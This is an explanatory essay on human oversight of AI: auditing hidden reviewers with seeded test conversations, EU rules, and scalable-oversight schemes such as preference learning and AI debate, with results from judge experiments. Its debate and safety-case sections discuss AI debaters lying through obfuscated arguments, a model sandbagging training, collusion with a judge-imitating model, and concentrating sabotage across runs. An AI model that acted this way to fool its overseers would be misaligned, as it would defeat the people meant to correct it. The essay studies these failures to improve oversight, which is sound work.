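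A false alarm can also get past the reviewer. On December 9, 2025, a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after ZeroEyes, another AI weapon detector, flagged a clarinet as a possible gun. Tyndall Air Force Base, which also uses ZeroEyes, says the system sends an alert if anything "even remotely resembles a gun". A person then decides whether the threat is real. This division of work is sensible because a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm but never sees a gun that the filter missed.

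The clarinet was a hard case. News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) reports that the student wore camouflage and a tactical vest for a dress-up day and held the instrument "in the position of a shouldered rifle". According to the Washington Post report quoted in Zalaznick's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun*, an officer had already searched classrooms when dispatchers said that a closer look at the image suggested a band instrument.

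A closer look at the same image therefore led to a different verdict. Reviewers of weapon alerts may have very little time for one. The head of VOLT, a similar service, told Education Week (2025) that its reviewers need to make a "quick, split-second decision". They watch a few seconds of video from before and after the incident.

The superintendent said that the Florida system had worked as intended. That is reasonable if not missing a gun matters more than almost anything else, but we can't tell much from a false alarm about how many real guns the system would catch.

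### Evidence that human checks help

A large experiment found far fewer critical flaws in AI agents' work when people had to approve it at several points. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out 280 social-science research projects, from choosing a question to drafting a paper. In half of the 200 main runs, the agents worked alone. In the others, a researcher had to approve the question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish, while fixed code handled the data and statistics. Three experts found critical flaws in 72% of the runs without these controls and 16% of the runs with them.

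The other 80 runs tested the human approvals and the fixed code separately:

| Share of runs that failed | With human approvals | Without human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

Across all rows, failures fell from 21 of 40 runs without human approvals to 13 of 40 with them. With so few runs, the true reduction could be from about zero to 40 percentage points. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the whole design reduces failures, but much weaker evidence that the human approvals contribute to the reduction.

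The results also depend on how Zhu and colleagues counted failures. They recorded a success if the researcher refused to publish a flawed paper. This makes sense for measuring safety, because the flaw went no further, but a researcher who rejected every paper would have had a failure rate of zero. In the main experiment, 35 of the 100 runs with human approvals lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect, but only 16 runs counted as failures, so the researchers presumably stopped at least 19 of the 35.

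In one of these projects, the agents tried to estimate how a Chinese rural health-insurance scheme affected inflammation. The fixed code ran a standard statistical test, which showed that the rural group covered by the scheme and the urban comparison group were already following different trends before the scheme began, so the comparison was unsound. The AI reviewers at first understated the problem, and the researcher eventually refused to approve the paper.

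The researchers had an advantage over most hidden reviewers because every run needed their approval, whether or not software had flagged a problem. They could therefore stop flawed papers that a filter would have passed.

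## How a review layer can be tested and disclosed

An outsider can test a hidden review layer by planting test conversations and counting how many lead to action. Suppose OpenAI let an auditor invent 300 conversations, some of them modelled on the man who asked about the car park and the rifle, and send them from ordinary accounts. The filter flags 270, and reviewers read all of these and escalate 216. The auditor then knows that the filter caught 90%, the reviewers caught 80% of what reached them, and the whole pipeline caught 72%. Someone at the company has to know which conversations are invented so that the police aren't called about them.

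### Six measurements

Seeded items are only one source of evidence. A company's own records can supply most of the others.

| Measurement | What it shows | How to make it look better |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on seeded items | How much known harm reviewers notice | Plant obvious cases, or warn the reviewers |
| Share of flags read | How much of the queue reaches a person | Make the filter flag less, or count flags that software closed |
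| Median reading time against time needed | Whether reviewers had time to judge the case | Leave cases open on the screen |
| Rate of overruling the machine | Whether reviewers ever depart from its verdict | Set a quota for overruling it |
| Disagreement between reviewers | The least they can be getting wrong | Show the second reviewer the first one's verdict |
| Random checks of unflagged items | How much harm the filter passes | Sample where harm is least likely |

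A catch rate measured on planted items applies only to harm that resembles those items. Ghanem suggests comparing how often people checking an AI system's work miss the system's own mistakes with how often they miss mistakes from another source. If reviewers miss 20% of the planted errors but 60% of the system's real ones, the test gives a catch rate of 80% when the rate for real errors is only 40%.

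The share of flags read means little without the number of flags, because a company can easily read every flag if its filter rarely raises one. The share also depends on what counts as reading, because a company could include flags that only another model screened.

An auditor can find out how long a case needs by having careful reviewers work through a sample without a deadline. The median time in the real queue can look adequate even when reviewers rush many cases. If 51 of 100 cases take three minutes and the other 49 take two seconds, the median is three minutes. The share of cases closed faster than anyone could read them is more informative, and a record of it would probably settle much of the dispute between Cigna and ProPublica.

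How often reviewers overrule a system is useful to know only alongside the system's error rate. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. If VioGén is wrong 5% of the time, the officers could be correcting every mistake, but if it is wrong 20% of the time, they are correcting at most a quarter of its mistakes.

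A reviewer can overrule the filter at a plausible rate without reading carefully. About three-quarters of the 65 flagged conversations in the earlier queue were false alarms. A reviewer who dismissed three-quarters of that queue at random would overrule the filter about as often as a perfect reviewer, but would catch only a quarter of the harmful conversations.

Disagreement between reviewers sets a minimum for their error rate. If two people judge the same cases separately and each case has a right answer, at least one of them must be wrong whenever they differ. Two reviewers who disagree on 10% of cases therefore have an average error rate of at least 5%. The true rate may be much higher, because this method can't detect cases where both make the same mistake.

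High agreement is also easy to reach when harm is rare. Two reviewers who each escalate 2% of cases at random will agree on 96% of all cases. Agreement is more informative when measured only on cases that at least one reviewer escalated, where these two would almost never agree.

### How many test items a claim needs

A perfect score on a short test only loosely limits how often reviewers might miss problems. If reviewers miss none of n seeded items, their true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is under 5% therefore takes about 60 items with no misses, and showing that it is under 1% takes about 300.

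The rule comes from asking how bad the reviewers could be and still get a perfect score by luck. If they miss a share p of harmful items, the chance of catching all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that remains plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The exact limits are 4.9% for 60 items and 0.99% for 300. *Counting the Bandages* uses the same calculation to work out when a user can safely stop checking an AI system's drafts. If checking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of 0.85%, the user first has to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

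If reviewers miss a single seeded item, the number of items needed to support a miss rate under 5% rises from 60 to about 95. Real reviewers will often miss more than one. If they miss 12 of 60 seeded items, the best estimate of the miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 32%.

These figures assume that the company runs one test and reports it whatever the result. Reviewers who miss 5% of harmful items have a 5% chance of a perfect score on 60 seeds. If the company repeats the test ten times with new seeds, the chance of at least one perfect score is 38%. An auditor can prevent this by fixing the number of tests in advance.

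Random checks of unflagged items need far larger samples. In the earlier example of a service with a million conversations a day, the filter passed about 990,000. If an auditor reads 3,000 of these and finds nothing harmful, the 3/n rule puts the harmful share of unflagged conversations below 0.1%, but that could still be almost 990 a day. Since the filter correctly flags 90 a day, it could be catching only 8% of harmful conversations. To show that no more than about ten a day get through, the auditor would have to read roughly 250,000 unflagged conversations without finding a harmful one.

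The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where risk is high or the system's confidence is low. For a filter, this could mean reading many of the conversations that scored just below its threshold. As with ranked flags, some of the sample should still be random. The EDPS also warns that sampling usually finds a mistake only after the decision has taken effect.

### What the law requires

The main EU rules on human oversight and on telling users about human readers do not require companies to publish their reviewers' error rates. The Digital Services Act comes closest, but it requires platforms to report error rates only for their software. The American cases over false claims of automation concerned what companies had told investors.

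Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems,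 on quality management, was finished by then.

Even once it applies, Article 14 will probably not cover OpenAI's review of dangerous users, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include monitoring a chatbot for misuse. Article 14 also does not set a required catch rate. Its most specific rule, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, concerns systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control, but the rule does not set a standard for their accuracy.

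Regulators may also struggle to enforce the part of the AI Act about automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. A provider could warn reviewers about over-reliance on AI while their employer gives them only ten seconds per case. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests are poorly suited to human oversight. An inspector would find it much easier to confirm that a stop button exists than to establish whether a tired reviewer would press it.

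The EDPS paper, which offers no legal interpretation and creates no duties, goes further than Article 14 on measurement. It recommends regular external audits of how much reviewers depend on the machine and calls for standard ways to measure how well human oversight works. It also describes a proposal to publish the results of such tests.

Privacy law can require a company to tell users that other people will receive their data. In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on how this duty works when the recipient may be unable to identify anyone. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments. It passed some of the comments, without names, to the consultancy Deloitte, but had not told the writers it would. The court held in *Judgment of the Court in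 Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that the duty to inform depended on whether the Board could identify the writers when it collected the comments, not on whether Deloitte could.

The case arose under the data-protection rules for EU institutions, but the law firm De Bandt argues that the findings also apply under the GDPR, which covers companies. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) applied the ruling to Project Lily, in which OpenAI's contractors rate real chats. On this reading, OpenAI must tell users about the contractors even if the contractors can't see usernames.

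According to Constantin, OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, and pointed to a help page only after the story came out. Cornelißen (2026) replies in *Project Lily* that OpenAI's help article on model training already gives the basis for the practice. The court's ruling does not settle whether a help page gives users enough notice. Google's Gemini carries a notice that people review some saved chats, and users are more likely to see that notice than a help page.

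A company could meet this duty while revealing very little about its reviewers. PayTechLaw's *Milestone in Data Protection* explains that companies may name recipients by category, so a notice might mention only "contractors who help improve our models".

### Do rules that demand a human help?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse, because people often can't do the checking these rules expect, but their presence makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable. He proposed that before institutions deploy an algorithm, they justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

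Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call a similar mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see a weakness in an algorithm and add a person to fix it, assuming that the strengths of both will combine. The result can instead be as slow as a person and as inflexible as a machine. Crootof and colleagues still see a place for people, but they want regulators to decide what the person is for and then regulate the whole system, including its design and the organisation around it, as regulators do for railways and nuclear reactors.

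The reviewer's purpose affects what an auditor should measure. Crootof and colleagues list several roles besides correcting errors, including protecting people's dignity and taking responsibility for a decision. A catch rate is the right test for someone whose job is to find threats, but a poor one for an official whose job is to hear a benefit claimant's side.

Some evidence supports the critics. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into groups that received different levels of help. Job-centre advisers had the authority to change its decisions, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. The EDPS also describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not,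 and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

Defenders of human oversight reply that better arrangements could prevent these failures. Sterz and colleagues, whose 2024 work the EDPS adopts, say that effective overseers need a way to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to override the system, and intentions that suit the job. The Polish advisers had a way to intervene but often lacked real freedom to override the system.

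Johann Laux goes further and proposes rules that build in distrust of the overseers. Organisations would rotate people in supervisory roles, involve several people in decisions, allow those affected to challenge the decisions in court, and publish the results of tests of human oversight. Laux accepts that this approach would not make AI systems risk-free, and the EDPS adds that it may not work where the organisation's own norms are biased.

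Both sides want evidence that a human check works before anyone relies on it, so they disagree less than they seem to. The critics are right about rules that only require a person to be present, because a company can satisfy such rules with an exhausted reviewer who has too many cases to check. Laux's proposal answers the critics better than Article 14 does, because published test results would show that such a reviewer is ineffective.

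### Reasons for secrecy

An auditor can disclose how many seeded items reviewers caught without revealing anything about users, because the auditor invented those conversations. Privacy is a good reason not to give outsiders real ones. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it intentionally limits the personal information its contractors see, and an audit that copied thousands of chats to another firm would undermine such limits.

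Reviewers also have reason to stay anonymous, since somebody they banned or reported to the police might want to find them. Figures for a large team pose little danger, but figures for a small one can point to individuals. TikTok had six moderators for Estonian in 2024, so an error rate for Estonian would have described the work of six people. The company could combine the figures for several small languages, but this would hide the differences between them.

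Abusers would benefit most from knowing where the checks are weak. If a company revealed that its reviewers miss most threats spread over several days, somebody planning violence could spread out their questions. An overall catch rate of 72% would help that person much less, because they still couldn't tell whether the system would catch them. A company can therefore publish the overall rate, show an auditor the details, and release those details once it has fixed the weakness. For example, Anthropic disclosed the eleven months of missing flags on its feedback platforms after turning the classifiers back on.

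Companies also have a less respectable reason for secrecy. A company that admits to missing 28% of harmful conversations looks worse than a competitor that publishes nothing, even if the competitor misses 60%. Few companies are likely to publish their results first, which is a good argument for requiring all of them to report results from the same test.

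## What scalable-oversight proposals assume about the human judge

An auditor can measure a reviewer's catch rate only on cases with known correct answers. Scalable oversight deals with cases where the correct answer may not be known to anyone, so its designers have to assume that the human judge is good enough. This section follows three proposals to the point where a person gives a verdict, because those assumptions are easiest to find there.

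### Learning from human preferences

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched pairs of short clips of an AI system's behaviour. For each pair, the person chose the better clip, rated the two equally good, or declined to compare them. Software then found the reward function, a rule for scoring behaviour, that best predicted these choices, and the system trained to earn high scores. Companies train chatbots in a similar way, but people compare two replies instead of two clips.

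The scores usually follow the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the gap between them into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2.20 gives 90%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model treats people's choices as a noisy reflection of each item's underlying strength. Disagreement between judges therefore counts as noise, even if the minority noticed something the majority missed.

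Suppose judges prefer reply A to reply B 90% of the time, but 10% of their labels are reversed, perhaps because they click the wrong button. A then wins 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of comparisons, and the inferred gap between the replies falls from 2.20 to 1.52 in log-odds.

| Errors in the labels | Share of labels favouring A | Inferred gap, r_A − r_B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% are random | 86% | 1.82 |
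| 10% are reversed | 82% | 1.52 |
| Most judges overlook a flaw in B | 30% | −0.85 |

In the first three rows A still gets the higher score, so training pushes the system in the right direction, but less strongly. More labels can make up for the weaker signal. The 2017 paper's model also assumes a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. If that assumption is right, the model can recover the full gap of 2.20 from the 86% in the second row.

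More labels won't help in the last row. Suppose the two replies are summaries of the conversation in which a man asked about a car park and later about a rifle. Summary A connects the two questions, while B confidently states that he is writing a thriller. If 70% of judges choose B because it reads better, the model learns to rate B higher, and a million more labels would only make the estimate of the judges' preference more precise. Training would then teach the system to write confident summaries that leave out the connection.

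### Debate

Judges might choose better if somebody pointed out what B had left out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AIs to do this to each other:

1. Both AIs see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, which can include attacks on the other's claims.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true, useful information.
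4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best strategy for both AIs is to tell the truth.

Irving and colleagues also proved that, with perfect play, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes. The judge needs only a reasonable amount of time.

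For example, suppose one AI, Alice, states how many primes there are below 2²⁰ (about a million) and how many are in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong half, and Alice has to split it in two and give a count for each part. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and test whether the last number is prime.

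The judge in the theorem is an algorithm that always does its small task correctly. If a human judge gets the last check wrong, the liar wins, no matter how well Bob, the honest debater, played the first 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and say that whether people are good enough judges is an empirical question.

Later versions of debate mostly lower the demands on the AIs rather than on the judge. The 2018 result allowed the honest debater unlimited computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that the honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge.

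*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) revisits debates that narrow to one small part of an argument. A known weakness of these debates is the obfuscated argument, a false argument broken up so that neither side can find the flaw. For example, Alice might claim that a huge number is prime because it has no factor in any of ten ranges. Bob can quickly show that it isn't prime, but finding a factor could take longer than anyone has. He will probably lose if he has to name a range that contains one.

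In the new protocol, Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true.
3. Alice picks a smaller claim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this until the claim is small enough for a person to judge.

Alice is rewarded only if she correctly says whether Bob's probability for a claim is too high or too low. If one of ten claims is false and neither AI can tell which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true, and Alice can't gain on average by challenging him.

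An honest Alice needs an argument that survives small doubts about its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this ρ-stability. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a probability of ρ × ε of changing. In their example, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. Some true claims have no stable argument, and the protocol rejects those. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in how the first version defined stability.)

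A person still decides the last round, and the theorem models human judgement as an oracle that answers every query correctly. With a ρ of 4 and an argument five levels deep, the last round counts 1,024 times as much as the first. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of at least 1/4,096, but one wrong verdict can change the payoff by as much as 1. In the worst case, a judge who errs in one final check in 4,000 could therefore eliminate the guaranteed payoff.

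### The 2025 safety-case sketch

In a safety case, a developer argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what such an argument would need if it relied on debate. Their imagined system does AI research for its developer in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for about 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developer resets the data centre.

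The argument makes four main claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a limit, ε, because debate training continues while the system is in use.
4. A system with an error rate of ε can't cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim assumes that the system doesn't deliberately avoid good strategies during training, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The second assumes that obfuscated arguments don't win and that human input is good enough. The fourth requires a setting where a few mistakes do little damage.

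The human input is mostly indirect, because a model trained to imitate human judges decides the debates. The developer therefore has to show that people's systematic error is limited and that the imitation adds little to it. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing people in trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where someone can check the answer. They acknowledge that good results might not carry over to other subjects, and that it is unclear how much systematic error is acceptable. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument.

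If the system takes 1,000 actions in a run and the error rate ε is 1%, about ten will be bad. The run is probably safe if sabotage takes 50 coordinated bad actions, but not if it takes five. The average can also hide errors concentrated in a few runs. Over 100 runs, the same rate allows 1,000 bad actions, enough to sabotage 20 runs with 50 bad actions each if the system could concentrate them there. The resets are partly meant to prevent such coordination.

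A finished paper must also pass several debates before the developer uses it. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad papers in each debate. If the judge's mistakes were independent, only one bad paper in 100,000 would pass five debates. But if a flaw that fools the judge once fools the judge every time, 10% would still pass.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They wrote the sketch to find out which evidence is missing.

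### Do judges beat chance?

All three proposals need judges who are right more often than wrong on the questions they are given. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes this assumption in its mathematical model. A judge with no ability chooses correctly between a right and a wrong answer half the time, and accuracy rises with ability.

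That is reasonable for a judge who guesses, but a judge misled by a skilled liar can do worse than a coin toss. A majority vote then lowers accuracy further. If five judges err independently and each has an 80% chance of being right, the majority is right 94% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) describe debate as an amplifier. It could help a judge who changes their mind when somebody points out a bias, but could make a judge who enjoys hearing that bias confirmed even more biased. Debate might therefore work only above some threshold of ability. They caution that this threshold is only an intuition, and propose testing it in experiments where people play the debaters as well as the judge.

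Jiang and colleagues conclude that a weak judge shouldn't have to settle a contest between two AIs. In their method, the AIs look for the exact point on which they disagree, and either may adopt the other's answer. With weaker AI models as judges, this gave 62.1% accuracy, compared with 49.2% for standard debate. But the researchers assume that the AIs are generally reliable, and accept that a dishonest model would threaten both methods, even though debate's main attraction was that it might work when one side lies.

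### Do their errors follow a pattern?

Researchers openly discuss the assumption that judges' errors are not systematic. Buhl and colleagues build their second claim around it, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can break it. The 2018 debate paper was already worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. It suggested several remedies:

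- taking a majority vote among randomly chosen judges
- giving better judges more weight
- changing the instructions or training the judges
- finding out which questions people can't judge, and not relying on their answers to those.

A majority vote helps only if most judges don't share the error. Weighting judges' responses requires some way to recognise the better judges, such as a test of reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute still lists this weighting as an open problem. Buhl and colleagues add that debaters could block questions on which people are likely to be biased.

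Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes a way to handle human errors when nobody knows which answers are wrong. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may replace up to that share of the human answers with his own. Alice can then win only with an argument that would hold up despite that many human errors.

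Suppose there are 1,000 possible questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can rewrite ten answers. If Alice's argument is a chain of five answers that must all be right, he can defeat it by changing one. If she needs a majority of 30 answers and 28 support her, he would have to change 13, which is over his limit, so she wins. This remedy favours arguments with plenty of independent support, much as ρ-stability does.

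It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring how accurate human judges are. People might be right about 99% of ordinary questions, but skilled debaters could steer every debate towards the other 1%. Irving makes this point and notes that researchers can at least see which questions trained debaters produce.

A commenter on the post raised another problem. If the pool contains a million questions, the same 1% lets Bob rewrite 10,000 answers. That is probably more than any one argument uses, so Bob could defeat true claims as easily as false ones.

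Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. One suggestion was to have teams of experts spend far more time on some of the questions and see how often the answers change. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. That would show how much caution is possible while still making useful progress, which might be less than safety requires.

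Irving also had to stop Bob from changing his decisions about which answers to reject. In one version, a frozen copy of Bob makes those decisions, and the protocol tests the copy on a sample of questions to ensure it doesn't reject too many. The theory works for AIs with unlimited computing power, but Irving is less sure about realistic ones.

Errors can also arise because the judge sees only part of the argument, even if every individual judgement is correct. In prover-estimator debate, the prover could use a word in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense elsewhere, and someone who judges only the last small claim can't notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a related objection, that existing protocols lack a good way to combine correlated evidence. If ten experiments all used the same faulty data, a judge who approved each one separately would count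 ten pieces of evidence when there was only one.

### Do they try, and are they who they seem?

The proposals generally assume, without saying so, that judges make an effort. A judge in a hurry may always choose the longer or more confident answer, which can do more harm than choosing at random, because random choices only add noise. Suppose careful judges pick the right answer to a hard question 60% of the time, and one judge in five always picks the longer answer. When the longer answer is wrong, the right one gets only 0.8 × 60% = 48% of the votes, so training rewards the wrong answer.

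Bonuses for agreeing with colleagues can have the same effect. The debate papers specify the AIs' rewards precisely but don't specify the judge's.

They also assume that the human judges make their own judgments. Buhl and colleagues consider whether the model that imitates judges might misrepresent them, perhaps by colluding with the system in training, but not whether the judges might pass their work to a chatbot, as some of OpenAI's contractors did. A developer who compared the imitation with "human" verdicts written by a similar AI would probably find excellent agreement, but this would show only that two AIs agree.

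A false claim of expertise would also be a problem. A debate about a drug trial might end on a statistical question that a statistician could answer at once but a layperson would have to guess at.

### Do they have time, and are there enough of them?

Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that "human time is expensive" and planned to have a model predict most of the human judge's verdicts. If the imagined research system took 10,000 actions in a run and a person needed five minutes to judge each, the whole run would take 833 hours to judge, or about 104 eight-hour shifts.

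A model that imitates judges solves this problem, but it also copies their systematic errors into every verdict. Buhl and colleagues note that the right number and type of judges still need to be worked out.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work by how many times the judge has to query the debate's transcript. It proves that for any problem debate can solve, this number needs to grow only with the logarithm of the problem's size. If each doubling in size adds one query, a problem a thousand times larger needs about ten more.

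The result limits the number of queries, but not the time a person needs to answer each one. The 2018 paper describes a hypothetical debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. Such debates are still powerful in theory, but Irving and colleagues expect that people might judge them less reliably. Irving and Askell expect people's direct answers to reflect mainly fast, intuitive thinking, whereas debate is supposed to draw on slower reasoning.

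AI models could also do the judging in stages, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, though someone would still have to establish that the first overseer could be trusted. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a debate-based version of this scheme would succeed 51.7% of the time when the final system was 400 Elo points ahead of the first overseer. In chess, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten points in eleven games.

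### Putting the judge's mistakes into the theorem

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, include the judge's mistakes in the mathematics. In their protocol, a person checks one AI's claim through a series of small tests, rejects it after any failure, and accepts it once enough tests have passed. The chance that a false claim passes a test is at most

1 − c(1 − q)

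where c is the lowest probability that the person carries out the test correctly, and q is the highest probability that a false claim passes a test carried out correctly.

The running example is a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet 100 requirements and breaks one, checking one requirement at random misses the problem 99% of the time. A perfect checker would need 299 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. A person who does 90% of checks correctly would need 332.

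Even when human error hardly affects how many bad schedules get through, it can cause many good ones to be rejected, because a good schedule has to pass every check. The guaranteed chance that the person does all 332 checks correctly is 0.9³³², which is practically zero. To guarantee that a good schedule passes 90% of the time, the person could get no more than about one check in 2,800 wrong.

In another example, a person has to check the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). They could redo the whole multiplication, which they are assumed to get right 93.8% of the time, so a wrong product could get through 6.2% of the time. Or they could do five simpler random tests, each of which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Even allowing for human error, the five tests together let a wrong product through at most 3.3% of the time and accept a right one at least 91% of the time.

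This advantage depends on how hard each task is for a person. Zhang and colleagues model c as rising with effort and expertise and falling with mental load, and represent fatigue by limiting the number of rounds. The numbers are illustrative, and if the full multiplication were half as demanding, it would also meet the 5% target. The model also takes effort as given and leaves out whether the person is willing to make it.

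The value of c is also hard to establish. It has to hold at every point in the conversation, even if the AI deliberately presents true information in a confusing way. Zhang and colleagues say that an average success rate is not enough, so a reviewer who catches 80% of seeded items has not shown that c is 0.8. They have not measured c in people, because their simulations used AI models as checkers. They propose an experiment in which people would review the same claims in one large check, in small checks with all the evidence supplied, or in small checks with evidence on request.

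## How people have performed as judges in oversight experiments

Researchers can measure how well people judge AI systems by asking them questions whose answers the researchers already know. The judge usually chooses between two answers, so guessing is right half the time. Some judges read a debate, while others hear from a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Researchers call the single-adviser setup consultancy and mostly use it as a weak baseline to compare debate against.

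### When debate helped

The first experiments found no benefit from debate. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) recruited 194 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to answer questions about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. The workers had 90 seconds with each story, too little time to read it. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a right answer, or about $16 an hour for a worker who was right 65% of the time. Quotations from the story made them more accurate, but adding a written argument for each answer did not help further.

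The writers in that experiment couldn't reply to each other. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the team added counter-arguments and allowed up to five minutes. It also chose its judges more carefully, hiring 32 freelancers through Upwork and keeping the 16 who did best in a trial. These judges were right on 72.2% of questions with the arguments and 74.8% without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

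Debate did better in experiments where the debaters could read the story and the judge could not. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, reported that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. In debates between people, 46% of the judges' errors came from mistakes by the honest debater, while in consultancy 52% came from advisers obscuring the evidence. Greater skill would make the first kind of error less common and the second more common.

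*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern with AI systems. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when advisers were. According to the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), people who read these debates answered correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no help.

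Part of that 28-point gain may come from judges learning what was in the story, since quotations alone had helped the Mechanical Turk workers. The ten-point gap between debate and consultancy better measures what the second debater adds, because a single consultant can also tell the judge what is in the story.

A debater could help in a similar way by quoting the man's question about the car park to a hidden reviewer who had time to read only his question about the rifle.

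### Judges with opinions of their own

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, surveyed 650 people on Prolific, paying about $16 an hour, and chose 68 of them to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. Each session took about 11 minutes.

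Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions. In 140 sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time.

The comparison favours debate, however, because Rahman and colleagues did not assign judges at random. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then picked the 51 who had engaged most thoughtfully to judge the debates. Some of the ten-point gap in final accuracy may therefore be because the debate judges were better and had more practice.

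In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had each of 507 Prolific participants judge only one case, so that practice on earlier cases could not affect their judgments. Participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, read three short rounds of argument between two AIs, and chose again. Average pay ranged from £10.40 to £19.63 an hour across groups.

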